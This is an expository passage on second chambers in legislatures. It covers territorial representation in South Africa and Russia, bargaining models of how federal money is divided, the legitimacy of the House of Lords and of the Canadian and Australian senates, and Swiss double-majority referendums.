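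Even so, the provinces did not always follow the party line. In 2012 the government proposed a traditional courts bill that would have strengthened chiefs' judicial powers. At public hearings many rural people, especially women, objected strongly. Several ANC-controlled provinces then opposed the bill, and it lapsed in 2014 without winning the five provinces it needed. Because delegates needed a mandate from their province, local opponents had somewhere to take their case, which they would have lacked if delegates had simply followed the party whip.

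The ANC's hold has since weakened. In 2024 it won outright majorities in only five provincial legislatures, the minimum needed to pass a provincial bill. The constitutional rules have not changed, but one dissenting province can now force the party to look for votes elsewhere.

### Equal seats under one leader

Every Russian region has kept two seats in the second chamber, but the way those seats are filled has changed. From 1996 they went automatically to each region's governor and the speaker of its legislature. Many governors had won their own elections and had little to fear from Moscow. In 1999 the chamber refused three times to dismiss the prosecutor general, Yury Skuratov, although President Boris Yeltsin wanted him removed.

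In 2000 President Vladimir Putin had the law changed so that regional governors and the speakers of regional legislatures lost their seats in Russia's Federation Council. Instead, each governor and each legislature would choose a representative. From 2005 to 2012 the president in effect chose the governors, who in turn chose half the chamber. Voters have elected most governors since then, but the president can still dismiss them. Constitutional amendments in 2020 also let him appoint up to 30 members. On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all 153 members who voted gave Putin permission to use troops abroad.

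The new selection rules cannot explain all of this, since Putin also brought the media, the courts and the other parties under control. But giving each region the same number of seats did not protect against it, because an equal division of votes among regions matters little if one person has power over the members who cast them.

Such a chamber can still be useful to a ruler. Baturo and Elgie (2018), in *Bicameralism and Bicameral Reforms in Democracy and Dictatorship in Comparative Perspective*, counted every change between one and two chambers from 1945 to 2016 in countries with more than half a million people, leaving out the first constitutions after independence. Dictatorships introduced second chambers 52 times and abolished them 43 times, while democracies introduced them 12 times and abolished them 18 times. Senegal created a senate in 1999, abolished it in 2001, restored it in 2007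 and abolished it again in 2012.

Baturo and Elgie argue that leaders can use seats in a second chamber as patronage, to reward supporters or keep possible rivals content. They found that dictatorships with partly or fully appointed senates lasted longer than others. Appointed senates may have helped these regimes survive, but secure rulers may also be more likely to set them up.

### What a majority is worth to a government

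In a democracy with disciplined parties, a second chamber's behaviour depends heavily on which parties have a majority there. Japan's government experienced this in 2025, when it lost its majority in the House of Councillors although the chamber's powers had not changed. If such majorities matter, governments that have one should find it easier to stay in office, and parties should consider the second chamber when they form a coalition.

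Druckman and Thies (2002), in *The Importance of Concurrence*, tested the first of these ideas on 202 governments in ten parliamentary democracies. Governments with a majority in the second chamber lasted substantially longer than those without one. Most second chambers in parliamentary systems cannot dismiss a government, so the effect probably works through policy. A government that keeps losing bills has less to show its supporters, and its parties may start to blame one another. However, parties that control both chambers may also have won a clearer election victory, which could keep them in office longer regardless of the second chamber.

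Druckman, Martin and Thies (2005), in *Influence without Confidence*, compared the coalitions that took office with the others that parties could have formed. They found that a coalition was more likely to take office if it would control the second chamber. Party leaders seem to anticipate trouble in that chamber when they choose partners.

Later work by Ganghof and Eppner, described earlier, suggests that parties have this preference only where the second chamber greatly restricts the choice of government. An average over many countries can hide this difference between them.

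Diermeier, Eraslan and Merlo (2007), in *Bicameralism and Government Formation*, modelled how parties bargain to form a government, fitted the model to data on real governments, and used it to estimate what would happen without a second chamber. They found that coalitions would be smaller but governments would last about as long, because parties would choose different partners. This is compatible with Druckman and Thies, because a majority in an existing second chamber can help a particular government survive even if abolishing the chamber would not make governments last longer on average.

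These studies deal with parties and hardly with territory. When a coalition takes in another party to win the second chamber, it gets the votes of that party's members from every state, and in return it may offer a ministry or a tax cut with no connection to any of those states. A second chamber can therefore be very strong without doing much for the units its seats are supposed to represent.

### Whom the members act for

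Members are most likely to act for their unit when people in that unit control their careers, the issue sets units against one another, and their party is divided or indifferent. These conditions held for Lucerne's members on the issue of Lucerne's museum, but they do not hold for most national legislation. A unit's government can get more reliable support from delegates it instructs, but the unit's voters may do better with senators they elect, particularly if they disagree with that government.

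Members vote by party where national parties control their nominations and prospects, but voting records probably understate what the units get from those parties. If a party needs seats in small states to win the second chamber, it may promise those states a subsidy before the election. Its members from large and small states will then all vote for the subsidy, and the vote will look like ordinary party discipline. None of the Swiss studies could detect this, because they took the parties' positions as given.

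This kind of influence depends on parties competing for a unit's seats. If one party is sure to win them, its leaders have less reason to offer the unit anything. If a ruler controls the selection of members in every unit, party leaders have no reason to offer anything, and the chamber acts for the government however many seats the smallest unit has.

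## When equal votes win small units a larger share

The earlier examples treated a pollution limit as a point on a line, and members from several states can all be content with the same limit. But a dollar spent in one state cannot also go to another. Many people expect an equal-unit chamber to give small states more than their proportional share of money, and simple arithmetic seems to support them. In the invented federation, states A and C each have ten votes in that chamber. Paying $100 to every resident costs $7 billion in A and $500 million in C, so a government short of votes in the chamber should turn to C first. C's members could ask for well over $100 per resident and their support would still cost less than A's. The political scientist Frances Lee has made a similar argument about the US Senate.

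This argument is incomplete because the bill must also pass the population chamber, where C has only five of the 100 seats. The government will need many of A's 70 members there, and the money that wins them over may also please A's members in the other chamber. Whether C can get extra money for its ten votes depends on how much the majorities in the two chambers overlap.

### Dividing a sum among five districts

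*Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, 2002) models this overlap, building on David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of a single chamber. In the model, each state has one or more districts of equal population. Each district has one member in the population chamber, and each state has one senator in the equal-unit chamber.

A random draw picks a member of the population chamber, who proposes how to divide a fixed sum among the districts. Both chambers then vote by simple majority, and neither can amend the proposal. If either chamber rejects it, a new draw picks another proposer. This continues until a proposal passes, and delay does not reduce the sum's value to members.

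Members of the population chamber want as much as possible for their own districts. They accept any offer at least as good as what they could expect from another draw. A senator agrees only if most districts in the state receive at least their expected amount.

The model distinguishes voting power from proposal power. Voting power is the ability to help pass or defeat a proposal, and small states have more of it per head because each has a senator. Proposal power is the right to put a division to a vote. Every district has the same chance of being the proposer, so small states have no advantage in proposal power. If they still gain, the reason must be their voting power.

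Suppose a state called North has three districts, while East and West have one each. A proposal needs support from three of the five districts and two of the three states, and North's senator agrees only if at least two of North's districts gain. There are ten ways to choose three of the five districts.

| Districts that gain | Number of combinations | Senators who agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
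| All three in North | 1 | North | Fails |
| Two in North, and either East or West | 6 | North and one other | Passes |
| One in North, and both East and West | 3 | East and West | Passes |

The equal-unit chamber rules out only the combination in which North governs alone. Any four districts could also pass a proposal, but a proposer has no reason to pay for a vote she does not need.

To see what each district can expect, suppose that every district's price is one fifth of the sum. The proposer pays two partners a fifth each and keeps three fifths. If she comes from North, she picks one partner at random inside North and one outside it. If she comes from East or West, she picks any two of the other districts at random. Every district is then a partner in half of the proposals that other districts make, and its expected share is:

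(1/5 × 3/5) + (4/5 × 1/2 × 1/5) = 3/25 + 2/25 = 1/5

The result matches the price, so nobody has a reason to behave differently. On average, North gets 60% of the money and East and West get 20% each, exactly in proportion to population. Any single division is much less equal, since two of the five districts get nothing.

East and West cannot hold out for more, even though North's members always need at least one of them. If both required a larger share for their votes than North's districts did, a proposer from East would take both partners from North and leave West out, and a proposer from West would do the same to East. East and West would then each be a partner in only three eighths of the proposals made by others. That is too few to sustain the larger share, which would fall again.

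### Why the senators' votes cost nothing extra

The equal shares in this example reflect a more general result. Ansolabehere and colleagues prove that a bare majority of states never requires more than a bare majority of districts. The reasoning is short if the number of states, *m*, is odd and every state has an odd number of districts, which makes the total number of districts, *n*, odd too.

Winning a state with *t* districts takes (*t* + 1)/2 of them. A bare majority of states is (*m* + 1)/2, which leaves out (*m* − 1)/2 states. Each state left out has at least one district, so the states in the majority together have at most *n* − (*m* − 1)/2 districts. The number of districts a proposer must pay is half the sum of the number of states in the majority and the number of districts in them. This is at most (*n* + 1)/2, a bare majority of all districts.

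A proposer has to pay enough districts to win the population chamber. By choosing them carefully, she can also win the equal-unit chamber without spending more. A small state therefore cannot get extra money for its senator's vote, and each of the *n* districts can expect 1/*n* of the money. The proof assumes that districts lie wholly inside states and that members from states of the same size behave alike.

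The model also assumes that senators follow their districts. Ansolabehere and colleagues checked this against votes on US spending bills from 1989 to 2000. Senators voted for a bill 90% of the time when most of their state's House members supported it, and still 64% of the time when most opposed it, so the assumption is too strict. But senators who agree more easily make the second majority even easier to win, which does not help small states.

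### Three conditions that favour small states

The result changes if the equal-unit chamber needs more than a simple majority, if it makes the proposals, or if the benefits are hard to divide within a state. Ansolabehere and colleagues work through an example of each. Some of their examples have four one-district states in addition to North, rather than two, for a total of seven districts.

| Small states beside North | Rule | Each small state | Each district in North | North in total |
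|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Simple majorities; population chamber proposes | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Two | Equal-unit chamber proposes | 27% | 15% | 46% |
| Four | Simple majorities; population chamber proposes | 14% | 14% | 43% |
| Four | Four of the five states must agree | 18% | 9% | 27% |
| Four | Benefits go to whole states | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The supermajority rule has the largest effect in the seven-district case. Any four states must include at least three of the four small ones, so proposers need their votes. A coalition with North takes two of North's districts and three small states. That makes five districts, one more than a majority in the population chamber. The small states can demand a larger share in return for the votes that the extra requirement makes necessary. If the population chamber also needed five of its seven votes, the gap would narrow to 16% for a small state and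 12% for a district in North.

American senators seem to understand this. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada called the filibuster, which relies on the Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate, "uniquely situated to protect a small state". Sarah Binder and Steven Smith examined 12 votes on changing this rule and found that coming from a small state had a statistically significant effect in only two. Ansolabehere and colleagues pooled 69 votes since the Second World War and found a large effect, with senators from small states more inclined to favour a stricter requirement. The larger sample is more convincing, though senators may have had other reasons to like a rule that lets a minority block a bill.

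Proposal power matters because proposers keep whatever is left after paying their partners. When the population chamber proposes, East and West together make two fifths of the proposals, the same as their share of the population. If the proposer is drawn from the three senators instead, they make two thirds. A small state could gain from this even if nobody chose it as a partner. Constitutions that reserve money bills for the population chamber therefore remove one of the main ways equal seats could bring small states more money.

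Some benefits cannot go to two districts in a state while leaving out the third. A motorway, a large dam or a river navigation scheme may serve a whole state or several neighbouring districts. If all benefits are like this, a proposer who wants the vote of North's senator has to pay for all three of its districts. For the same money, she could win the votes of three senators from small states. North's vote is therefore more expensive in the equal-unit chamber, and North has to accept less per district to be worth including.

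Indivisible benefits have this effect only when there is a second chamber. In the population chamber alone, North would need one small state to reach four of the seven votes, and each district could still expect one seventh of the benefits. With the equal-unit chamber, North needs two partners.

There must also be enough small states to form a winning coalition without North. In the five-district case, East and West have only two votes in the population chamber, so every winning coalition would have to include North. If benefits are indivisible and nothing is lost by waiting, North could then expect the entire sum and the small states nothing, even under a rule that may favour small states in another federation.

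### How equal seats can help large states

Parameswaran (2018), in *Bargaining and Bicameralism*, argues that adding a chamber with equal seats for each state may leave small states worse off than having only a chamber apportioned by population. Members from the same large state may want different things, although the usual case for equal seats assumes they will act together against everyone else. For example, a New York City subway is worth little to an upstate district, whose representative may do better by trading favours with a small state.

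Small-state members may even be the preferred partners. If they expect to get little from the bargaining, they will accept less in return for their votes, and members from large states will want to include them. The danger of large states combining is therefore least convincing when small states do badly.

An equal-unit chamber adds senators who want as much money as possible for their state. When a senator makes the proposal, she spreads money across her state's districts, and the members who represent those districts in the population chamber, otherwise a loose group, support it as a bloc.

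A bloc of home-state votes in the population chamber is more useful to a senator from a large state. Suppose that chamber has 101 members, so a proposal needs 51 votes. A senator whose state has 30 districts can start with 30 votes and needs 21 more, while a senator from a one-district state needs 50 more. The senator from the large state pays fewer outsiders and can keep more of the money at home. Parameswaran calls this the reduced-requirement effect. In his model, small states that already do badly with one chamber do even worse with two, unless the second chamber greatly increases their power to make proposals.

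This model and the one by Ansolabehere and colleagues give different results partly because their senators want different things. Suppose a bill gives $90 million to one of North's three districts and nothing to the others. Ansolabehere and colleagues assume that North's senator will oppose the bill, because two of the three districts gain nothing. The senator in Parameswaran's model cares about the state's total, so the $90 million counts in the bill's favour wherever in North it goes.

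The models also differ in who can propose. In Ansolabehere and colleagues' basic version, only members of the population chamber make proposals, and each looks after one district, so none has a reason to unite North's delegation. When they let senators propose, small states gain because they make more of the proposals. Parameswaran weighs this advantage against the larger amount a big state keeps when its own senator proposes. Which effect is greater depends on the number and sizes of the states.

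Neither account of what senators want is clearly right. Parameswaran cites research showing that US senators have statewide interests that differ from the local interests of House members. The voting figures from Ansolabehere and colleagues don't show which account is correct, because a bill that helps most of a state's districts will usually raise the state's total too. Some senators probably care about the total and others about how many communities can see a benefit. So counting a small state's votes is not enough to tell whether it will get more money.

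### What governments actually spend

Dragu and Rodden (2010) compared central government grants in nine federations in *Representation and Regional Redistribution in Federations*. They found that units with more seats per head received more money per head in all but Spain. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the most over-represented units could expect more than twice as much per head as the most under-represented, other things being equal. Unequal proposal power could explain much of this difference, particularly in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where both chambers over-represent some units.

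In *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, Knight (2004) studied local projects that the US Congress wrote into spending bills for 1995 to 2003. Compared with projects from the House, those from the Senate favoured small states. He attributed 43% of this bias to small states' extra seats per head on the Senate committee that drafts these bills, which is a form of proposal power, and another 43% to the lower cost of winning their votes. The second finding supports the simple argument about C, but Knight assumed that each chamber drew up its own list of projects and that Congress then merged the two. His model therefore leaves out the overlap between majorities that, in the model by Ansolabehere and colleagues, lets a proposer win senators' votes without extra spending.

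During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress passed four packages of aid to state and local governments. *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (Clemens and Veuger 2021) found that each additional member of Congress per million residents was associated with about $670 more aid per resident. Most of this advantage came from general aid, which Congress distributed by formulas with a minimum amount for each state. A proposer cannot use such a formula to pay only two of North's three districts, so the aid resembled an indivisible benefit. Accounting for lost tax revenue, unemployment and the size of each state's public sector changed the estimate little.

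These figures do not show how much each condition contributes, because several occur together in the US Senate, which requires a supermajority for most bills, can shape spending proposals, and votes on many benefits that go to whole states. Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa, in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?*, also warn that earlier studies confused the effect of a state's size with that of its population growth. Small US states probably do gain, but equal votes alone are a weak explanation.

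### Taxes, ideology and parties

The bargaining models start with a fixed sum and leave out where it comes from. Dragu and Rodden model a single body in which all the states vote and the proposer also sets a national tax. The proposer looks for poor states with many votes, because they have little income to lose and are cheap to compensate. More votes always help a state in this model, rich or poor. In one example, raising a state's votes from three to five out of 15 raises its expected income from 3.2 to about 6.3. Four fifths of the increase comes from making more proposals and the rest from being a more attractive partner.

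Real legislators care about more than money for their districts. A government may offer a senator a new bridge in return for her vote on pollution limits. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that members with moderate views could get more in return for such votes, whatever the size of their state, although the researchers did not model this with two chambers.

Parties also affect which legislators are chosen as coalition partners. In the models, proposers seek the votes they can win with the least spending, but a party leader may prefer to reward loyal members or help one who is about to lose an election. Clemens and Veuger found that after the Democrats took control of both chambers and the presidency in 2021, states with entirely Democratic delegations gained about $300 per person relative to states with entirely Republican ones.

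## How public acceptance decides whether powers are used

Second chambers often choose not to use their powers, although the bargaining models assume that legislators use every vote they have. The House of Lords can reject outright the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws, but it rejected none from 1969 to 1999.

Meg Russell argued in *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013) that powers and composition alone cannot explain such restraint. Strength also depends on perceived legitimacy, because every second chamber sometimes has to challenge a chamber that voters elected.

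Members of a second chamber who expect voters and the press to call them illegitimate are reluctant to defeat the government. Ministers who expect the public to side with them can reverse a defeat with little political damage, and members can foresee this, which gives them even less reason to try. Public support makes members bolder and ministers readier to compromise. Hruška (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy as a third dimension of bicameralism*, reads Russell as saying that support can partly make up for weak powers but cannot replace them.

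In the pollution example, the equal-unit chamber's favourite policy is 60 and the population chamber's is 40. With an existing policy of 70, the equal-unit chamber could use its absolute veto to hold out for 50. Now suppose its members fear a public backlash if they reject a bill, and would accept a policy 10 points further from 60 than they otherwise would to avoid one. They will then accept 40. They will also accept 40 if the existing policy is 50, which the veto would otherwise have kept in place. In both cases the population chamber gets what it would have got if there were no veto, and the voting record contains no rejections.

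### The Lords before and after 1999

Britain changed the membership of its second chamber in 1999 but not its powers. Of the 640 hereditary peers registered to attend before the reform, 301 were Conservatives and 19 were Labour. All but 92 hereditary peers lost their seats, and no party had a majority among the remaining members, most of whom were appointed.

*A Stronger Second Chamber?* (Russell 2010) concluded that the House of Lords had become stronger, though many people had expected it to become weaker. Its figures include the number of bills on which the Lords insisted on an amendment after the Commons had rejected it. By contrast, the political scientist Matthew Flinders used Lijphart's method and lowered Britain's score from 2.5 to 1.75.

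| Period | Government | Defeats per year | Bills on which the Lords insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 75 | 4 |
| 1979–97 | Conservative | 11 to 15 | 3 |
| 1997–2001 | Labour | 27 before the reform, 24 after | 5 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 63 | 17 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 43 | 11 |

After the reform, the Lords became more willing to insist on their amendments, although they had defeated Labour governments more often in the 1970s than they did in the 2000s. In the three years from October 1974, the Commons rejected more than 400 Lords amendments, and the Lords nearly always gave way. From 2001 to 2005, they insisted on changes to 17 bills, including two on which they insisted four times.

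Party numbers cannot easily explain this. In 1975–76 the Lords had 292 active Conservatives, 149 Labour members and 30 Liberals, so the Conservatives would usually have had the votes to insist. After 1999 they needed allies. The Liberal Democrats sided with the government in only 12 of its 283 defeats between 1999 and 2005. The opposition therefore pressed its objections further when no party could dominate the Lords, as one would expect if peers had previously doubted their right to insist.

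Other things had changed too. Tony Blair had much larger majorities in the Commons than Labour in the 1970s, and some of his bills, such as those on terrorism, were very controversial. The Lords had already insisted four times on changes to the European Parliamentary Elections Bill in 1998, before most hereditary peers left.

Surveys give more direct evidence. In 2007, 76% of the peers who answered said that the reform had made the Lords more legitimate, and 86% said that peers had become more confident in demanding policy changes. Peers have an obvious interest in thinking so, but in a 2004 survey 57% of MPs also thought the Lords more legitimate. Among Labour MPs, whose government had carried out the reform, the figure was 75%, which implies that only about a third of other MPs agreed.

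Ministers also changed their behaviour. From 1997 they had to give colleagues a written plan for getting each bill through the Lords. They sometimes refused concessions to MPs so that they could offer them to peers later. By contrast, former ministers from the 1974–79 government told Russell they had paid the Lords little or no attention. The requirement for a written plan began two years before the hereditary peers were removed, so their removal cannot be the only cause of the change.

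Between 1999 and 2006, ministers largely accepted four in ten of their defeats in the Lords and made minor concessions on another 17%. The Lords were more likely to win on major policies than on minor ones, so ministers were not just accepting harmless amendments. Ministers sometimes also feared their own MPs. In 2008 the government dropped a plan to hold terrorist suspects for 42 days without charge after the Lords rejected it. The Commons had approved the plan by only nine votes.

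### The Lords up to 2026

Russell predicted that Conservative governments would face frequent defeats too, and they did. In October 2015 the Lords voted to delay regulations cutting tax credits, and ministers dropped the cuts the next month. Conservative ministers lost 128 votes in the 2021–22 session, a record according to Rodgers in *Ping Pong*.

The tax credits dispute also gave peers a reason to be careful. David Cameron's government responded with a review that proposed ending the Lords' veto over such regulations. The government did not act on the proposal, but a British government with a Commons majority can threaten to cut the Lords' powers by ordinary law.

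Peers continued to challenge the government after Labour returned to office in 2024. They gave way on AI and copyright in June 2025, but in December they defeated the government again on the Employment Rights Bill, one of its main measures (Nation.Cymru, *No 10 determined to pass workers' rights Bill before Christmas despite setback*, 2025). The bill became law the following week.

In April 2026 the Lords insisted on amendments to three more government bills in 12 days. The division lists in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026) and *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) show majorities of 81, 75 and 151. The vote on the schools bill came two days before the last hereditary places disappeared, but the result did not depend on them. Without 92 of its 316 votes, the winning side would still have won by 224 to 165.

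Peers are more cautious about rejecting whole bills than regulations. In the 2007 survey, 66% agreed that the Lords should not block a government bill at second reading, but 23% said the same of regulations. In early December 2026, the government's bill on the legacy of the Northern Ireland Troubles passed its second reading in the Lords despite a Conservative amendment (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026).

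The House of Lords' right to exist in its current form is still in dispute. In *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue*, Opher (2026) attacks a system of unelected peers and favoured appointees. In *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, Horne (2026), who worked for committees of both Houses, replies to such criticism that the Lords' job is to revise bills and conduct inquiries, and that peers' expertise helps them do it well. Opher and Horne disagree more about what entitles peers to do this work than about what the work is.

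Mahmood (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham says he won't hold back on early changes* that Burnham, then seeking the Labour leadership, wanted to shrink the Lords and replace it with a senate representing the regions. If elected, the senate might be much stronger than the Lords even without new powers. Russell noted in 2012 that an elected chamber that used the Lords' existing powers more freely would be among the stronger second chambers in parliamentary systems.

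### Canada's unused veto

Canada's Senate has seldom used its absolute veto against a government. In 1988 its Liberal majority held up a free trade agreement with the United States until an election, then let it through after the Conservative government won. In 1991 a government bill on abortion failed on a tied vote in the Senate.

For most of the Canadian Senate's history, prime ministers gave the seats largely to their own supporters. Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015, repeatedly questioned whether the Senate should exist. But in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that abolition would require the consent of every province.

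Justin Trudeau changed Canada's Senate without amending the constitution. In 2014, while in opposition, he expelled Liberal senators from his parliamentary party. From 2016 an independent board recommended candidates to the prime minister, who still made the final choice. Most of the new senators joined groups with no ties to a party in the Commons, and in 2017 the Senate changed its rules to recognise such groups. By the time Trudeau left office in March 2025, he had filled most of the 105 seats.

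Canada's more independent Senate proposed more changes to government bills but usually gave way if the Commons refused. In 2016 senators voted to extend assisted dying to people who were not close to death. The Commons rejected this, and the Senate accepted the narrower law. In 2021 senators voted to end the exclusion of people whose only condition was a mental illness after 18 months. The government agreed but extended the period to 24 months. In June 2025 the Senate passed Mark Carney's bill to speed up major projects unamended, within a week of receiving it.

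These cases fit Russell's argument. Independence gave senators a better claim to be heard, but voters had not chosen them, so they had little standing for a long fight with the Commons. A more practical explanation is that a party leader can organise a large bloc of senators to vote the same way through several rounds, while independents have to build a new majority each time. In 2026 the Senate had the same power over ordinary bills as before the reform, and senators still had no mandate from voters.

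### Australia's elected Senate

Even a directly elected chamber can face doubts about its legitimacy. Critics of Australia's Senate object that New South Wales, with 8.1 million people in 2020, has as many seats as Tasmania, with 540,000. In 1992 Paul Keating, then prime minister, called senators "unrepresentative swill". Defenders can answer that proportional representation makes the Senate's party balance closer to how people voted than the party balance in the House of Representatives.

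Willumsen, Goetz and Stecker, in *Sizeable Representation?*, studied whether this doubt restrains senators. They compared the timing of senators' parliamentary questions and amendments over 30 years, and interviewed serving senators. Members of both chambers widely accept that the Senate should hold the government to account, but fewer agree that it should make policy. *Sizeable Representation?* concludes that senators concentrate on the first role because accusations of illegitimacy could hurt their party at the next election. The interviews matter because publicity could also explain the timing, since a question that embarrasses a minister may attract more attention than an amendment.

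*'Not parliamentary?'* argues that in the 1975 dispute the constitution clearly allowed the Australian Senate to block the money bill, but people disagreed about whether it should because it had not used such powers before. The Senate kept its powers afterwards. Only a referendum can remove them, and voters had approved just eight of 44 proposed constitutional changes when *The Australian Senate* appeared. Australian senators therefore have less reason than British peers to worry about losing their powers, but they have more to fear from voters.

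### Putting a number on legitimacy

Russell did not measure legitimacy, but Mueller and colleagues tried to for 14 countries. They gave each second chamber up to one point for each of three kinds of legitimacy.

Input legitimacy concerns who chooses the members. A chamber gets one point if voters elect it directly or if regional governments sit in it, as in Germany. It gets none if its members are appointed or if regional legislatures elect them. The Czech Senate gets half a point because few people vote in its elections.

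Throughput legitimacy concerns how well the chamber works, which the index measures only by the quality of debate. André Bächtiger, a specialist in parliamentary deliberation, gave each chamber a mark from 0 to 4 for how well members justify their positions and respect one another. A chamber needs at least 2 to earn the point. Switzerland and the United Kingdom got 3, Ireland got 2, and the other eleven got 1.

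Output legitimacy concerns whether people are satisfied with what the chamber does. A chamber scores this point if no one has seriously tried to abolish or greatly reform it in recent decades.

| Country | Lijphart's score, as corrected | Input | Throughput | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| United States | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Germany | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
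| Australia | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| France | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Italy | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Austria | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Mueller and colleagues add legitimacy to Lijphart's score rather than multiplying by it, because they think a chamber can have power without legitimacy. International tribunals, for example, make important decisions that many people regard as illegitimate. Multiplying would have given the Dutch Senate a score of 0, the same as the Austrian Bundesrat, even though only the Dutch chamber can veto every bill. But adding lets a chamber with little power to change laws gain a point for polite debate.

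The scores are too coarse to reflect the changes that led Russell to propose a third dimension. Hereditary and appointed members both score zero for input, so removing most hereditary peers in 1999 would not have raised the Lords' score, and Canada's new appointment process would not have raised the Senate's. The index lowers Lijphart's score for Britain by half a point, citing Russell's 2010 article, although that article found that the Lords had become stronger.

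The throughput score depends on one person's judgment. Bächtiger thought the US Senate would once have earned a 2, before the parties became so polarised. The extra point would have tied the United States with Switzerland.

Attempts at reform are also a poor guide to public opinion, because politicians usually start them. Ireland and Italy get no output point, although Irish voters refused to abolish their Senate in 2013 and Italian voters rejected a reform in 2016 that would have greatly weakened theirs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that many Italians were really voting against the prime minister, Matteo Renzi. If so, that is another reason not to use reform attempts to measure what people think of a chamber.

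### What goes with a high score

Mueller and colleagues then compared the index with economic and political data from 29 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Fifteen of them had one chamber and scored 1. The researchers adjusted for income per head, the share of people aged 65 or over, left-wing parties' share of government, and how widely the political system shares power.

| Measure | Difference for each extra point on the index |
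|---|---|
| Government spending | 1.5% of GDP lower |
| Tax revenue | 1.3% of GDP lower |
| Public employees | 2.0 percentage points lower, as a share of all employment |
| Central government's share of revenue | 4.9 percentage points lower |
| Central government's share of spending | 4.0 percentage points lower |
| Regional self-rule | 3.1 points higher on a separate index |

All six relationships were statistically significant. The index had no clear relationship with the number or extent of liberalising economic reforms between 1973 and 2013. Second chambers may block some reforms, but right-leaning chambers may encourage others, so the two effects could cancel out.

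Taken literally, the first figure means that a country with Switzerland's score would spend 9% of GDP less than a country with one chamber. The data cannot show that the second chamber is the reason, because the comparison did not separate its effect from that of federalism. The four countries with the highest scores, Switzerland, the United States, Germany and Australia, are all federations. Their constitutions would give the regions considerable autonomy even if their second chambers were weak. Powerful regions may also have demanded a strong second chamber when the federation began.

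It is also unclear how much the legitimacy score adds. Without it, the relationships with government spending and tax revenue were no longer statistically significant. But including it raised the share of variation in spending that the model explained only from 35% to 40%, and lowered the share for regional self-rule from 64% to 57%. With so few countries, these differences are weak evidence that the new index measures strength better than Lijphart's.

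### Whose acceptance matters

Hruška objects that Russell's argument concerns perceptions, but the index records the judgments of experts and politicians. He interviewed 30 Czech citizens and 14 of the country's 81 senators. Most of these senators did not think that low turnout made their chamber less legitimate, since everyone had been free to vote. They pointed to their personal victories, their ties to their districts and their calmer debates. Citizens cared more about what the Senate did for them, and many did not know what that was.

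The senators had a reason to defend their own chamber, and neither group was a representative sample. But the gap matters because the two groups affect different decisions. Senators' own beliefs help determine whether they challenge the government. Ministers then judge whether voters will care if the government ignores the challenge. Hruška thinks senators' beliefs matter most because senators decide whether to act. That is probably right for a chamber with an absolute veto, but a chamber that can only delay a bill depends more on what ministers think the public will accept.

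Public opinion may also be weak because people know little about second chambers. In a 2005 Austrian survey, 91% of respondents said they did not know what the Bundesrat was for. *The Senate's new role in protecting our democracy* describes research in which Australians gave wrong answers to basic questions about their much more powerful Senate. Ministers may therefore have a good deal of freedom to portray a defeat as useful criticism or as obstruction.

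### A separate cause or a result

Legitimacy depends partly on composition. The 1999 reform brought the Lords' party balance closer to the national vote, which Russell gives as one reason peers became more confident. The reform also gave the Liberal Democrats a deciding vote. Both changes happened on the same day, so their effects cannot be fully separated in the British case.

Composition and powers alone don't adequately explain a second chamber's strength. In the 1970s the Lords had a hostile majority and could delay most bills, yet they rarely insisted on an amendment. Most plausibly, composition affects a chamber's strength by changing both who has the votes and whether members feel entitled to use them. To test this properly, researchers would need to survey members and the public before and after a reform. Inferring legitimacy from how often a chamber defeats the government would be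 circular, because legitimacy is supposed to explain those defeats.

Good performance can increase acceptance, but not reliably. Critics of the Dutch Senate call it redundant when it doesn't use its veto and undemocratic when it does, much like the dilemma attributed to Sieyès. A chamber may do better by being selective about which bills it blocks. In a 2005 poll, about two thirds of Britons thought the Lords were at least sometimes justified in blocking a bill with little public support, even if the governing party had promised it at an election. Whether the Lords have enough public backing to stop a bill may therefore depend on the bill.

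## Double majorities that count the same votes by person and by unit

Under a double majority, a proposal must win both a count based on population (or another weight, such as money paid in) and a count of units. The same people vote once on the same question, so the two counts can disagree only because support varies between units. This avoids most of the complications that obscure the effect of equal seats for each unit in a second chamber, whose members also have parties and careers and often face voters on a different date from the other chamber.

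Suppose the invented federation holds a referendum with equal turnout everywhere, and 60% of voters in State A vote yes but only 40% do in B and in C. The proposal wins 54% of the national vote but fails because it has a majority in only one of the three states. Even if everyone in A votes yes, bare majorities in B and C, together only a little over 15% of all voters, can defeat the proposal.

### Ten Swiss vetoes

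Every amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Parliament can propose an amendment, and so can any campaign that collects 100,000 signatures for a popular initiative. Ordinary laws never need a majority of cantons.

The majority of voters in a canton decides that canton's vote. Twenty cantons have one vote each, and Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft and the two Appenzells have half a vote each, for a total of 23. A proposal needs 12 votes to pass, so an 11.5–11.5 tie defeats it. Before Jura became a canton in 1979, the total was 22.

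Up to 2020, the cantons stopped ten proposals that most voters had approved.

| Year | Proposal | Voters in favour | Cantonal votes, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | Weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5 to 12.5 |
| 1955 | Protection of tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 to 15 |
| 1970 | Federal finances | 55.4% | 9 to 13 |
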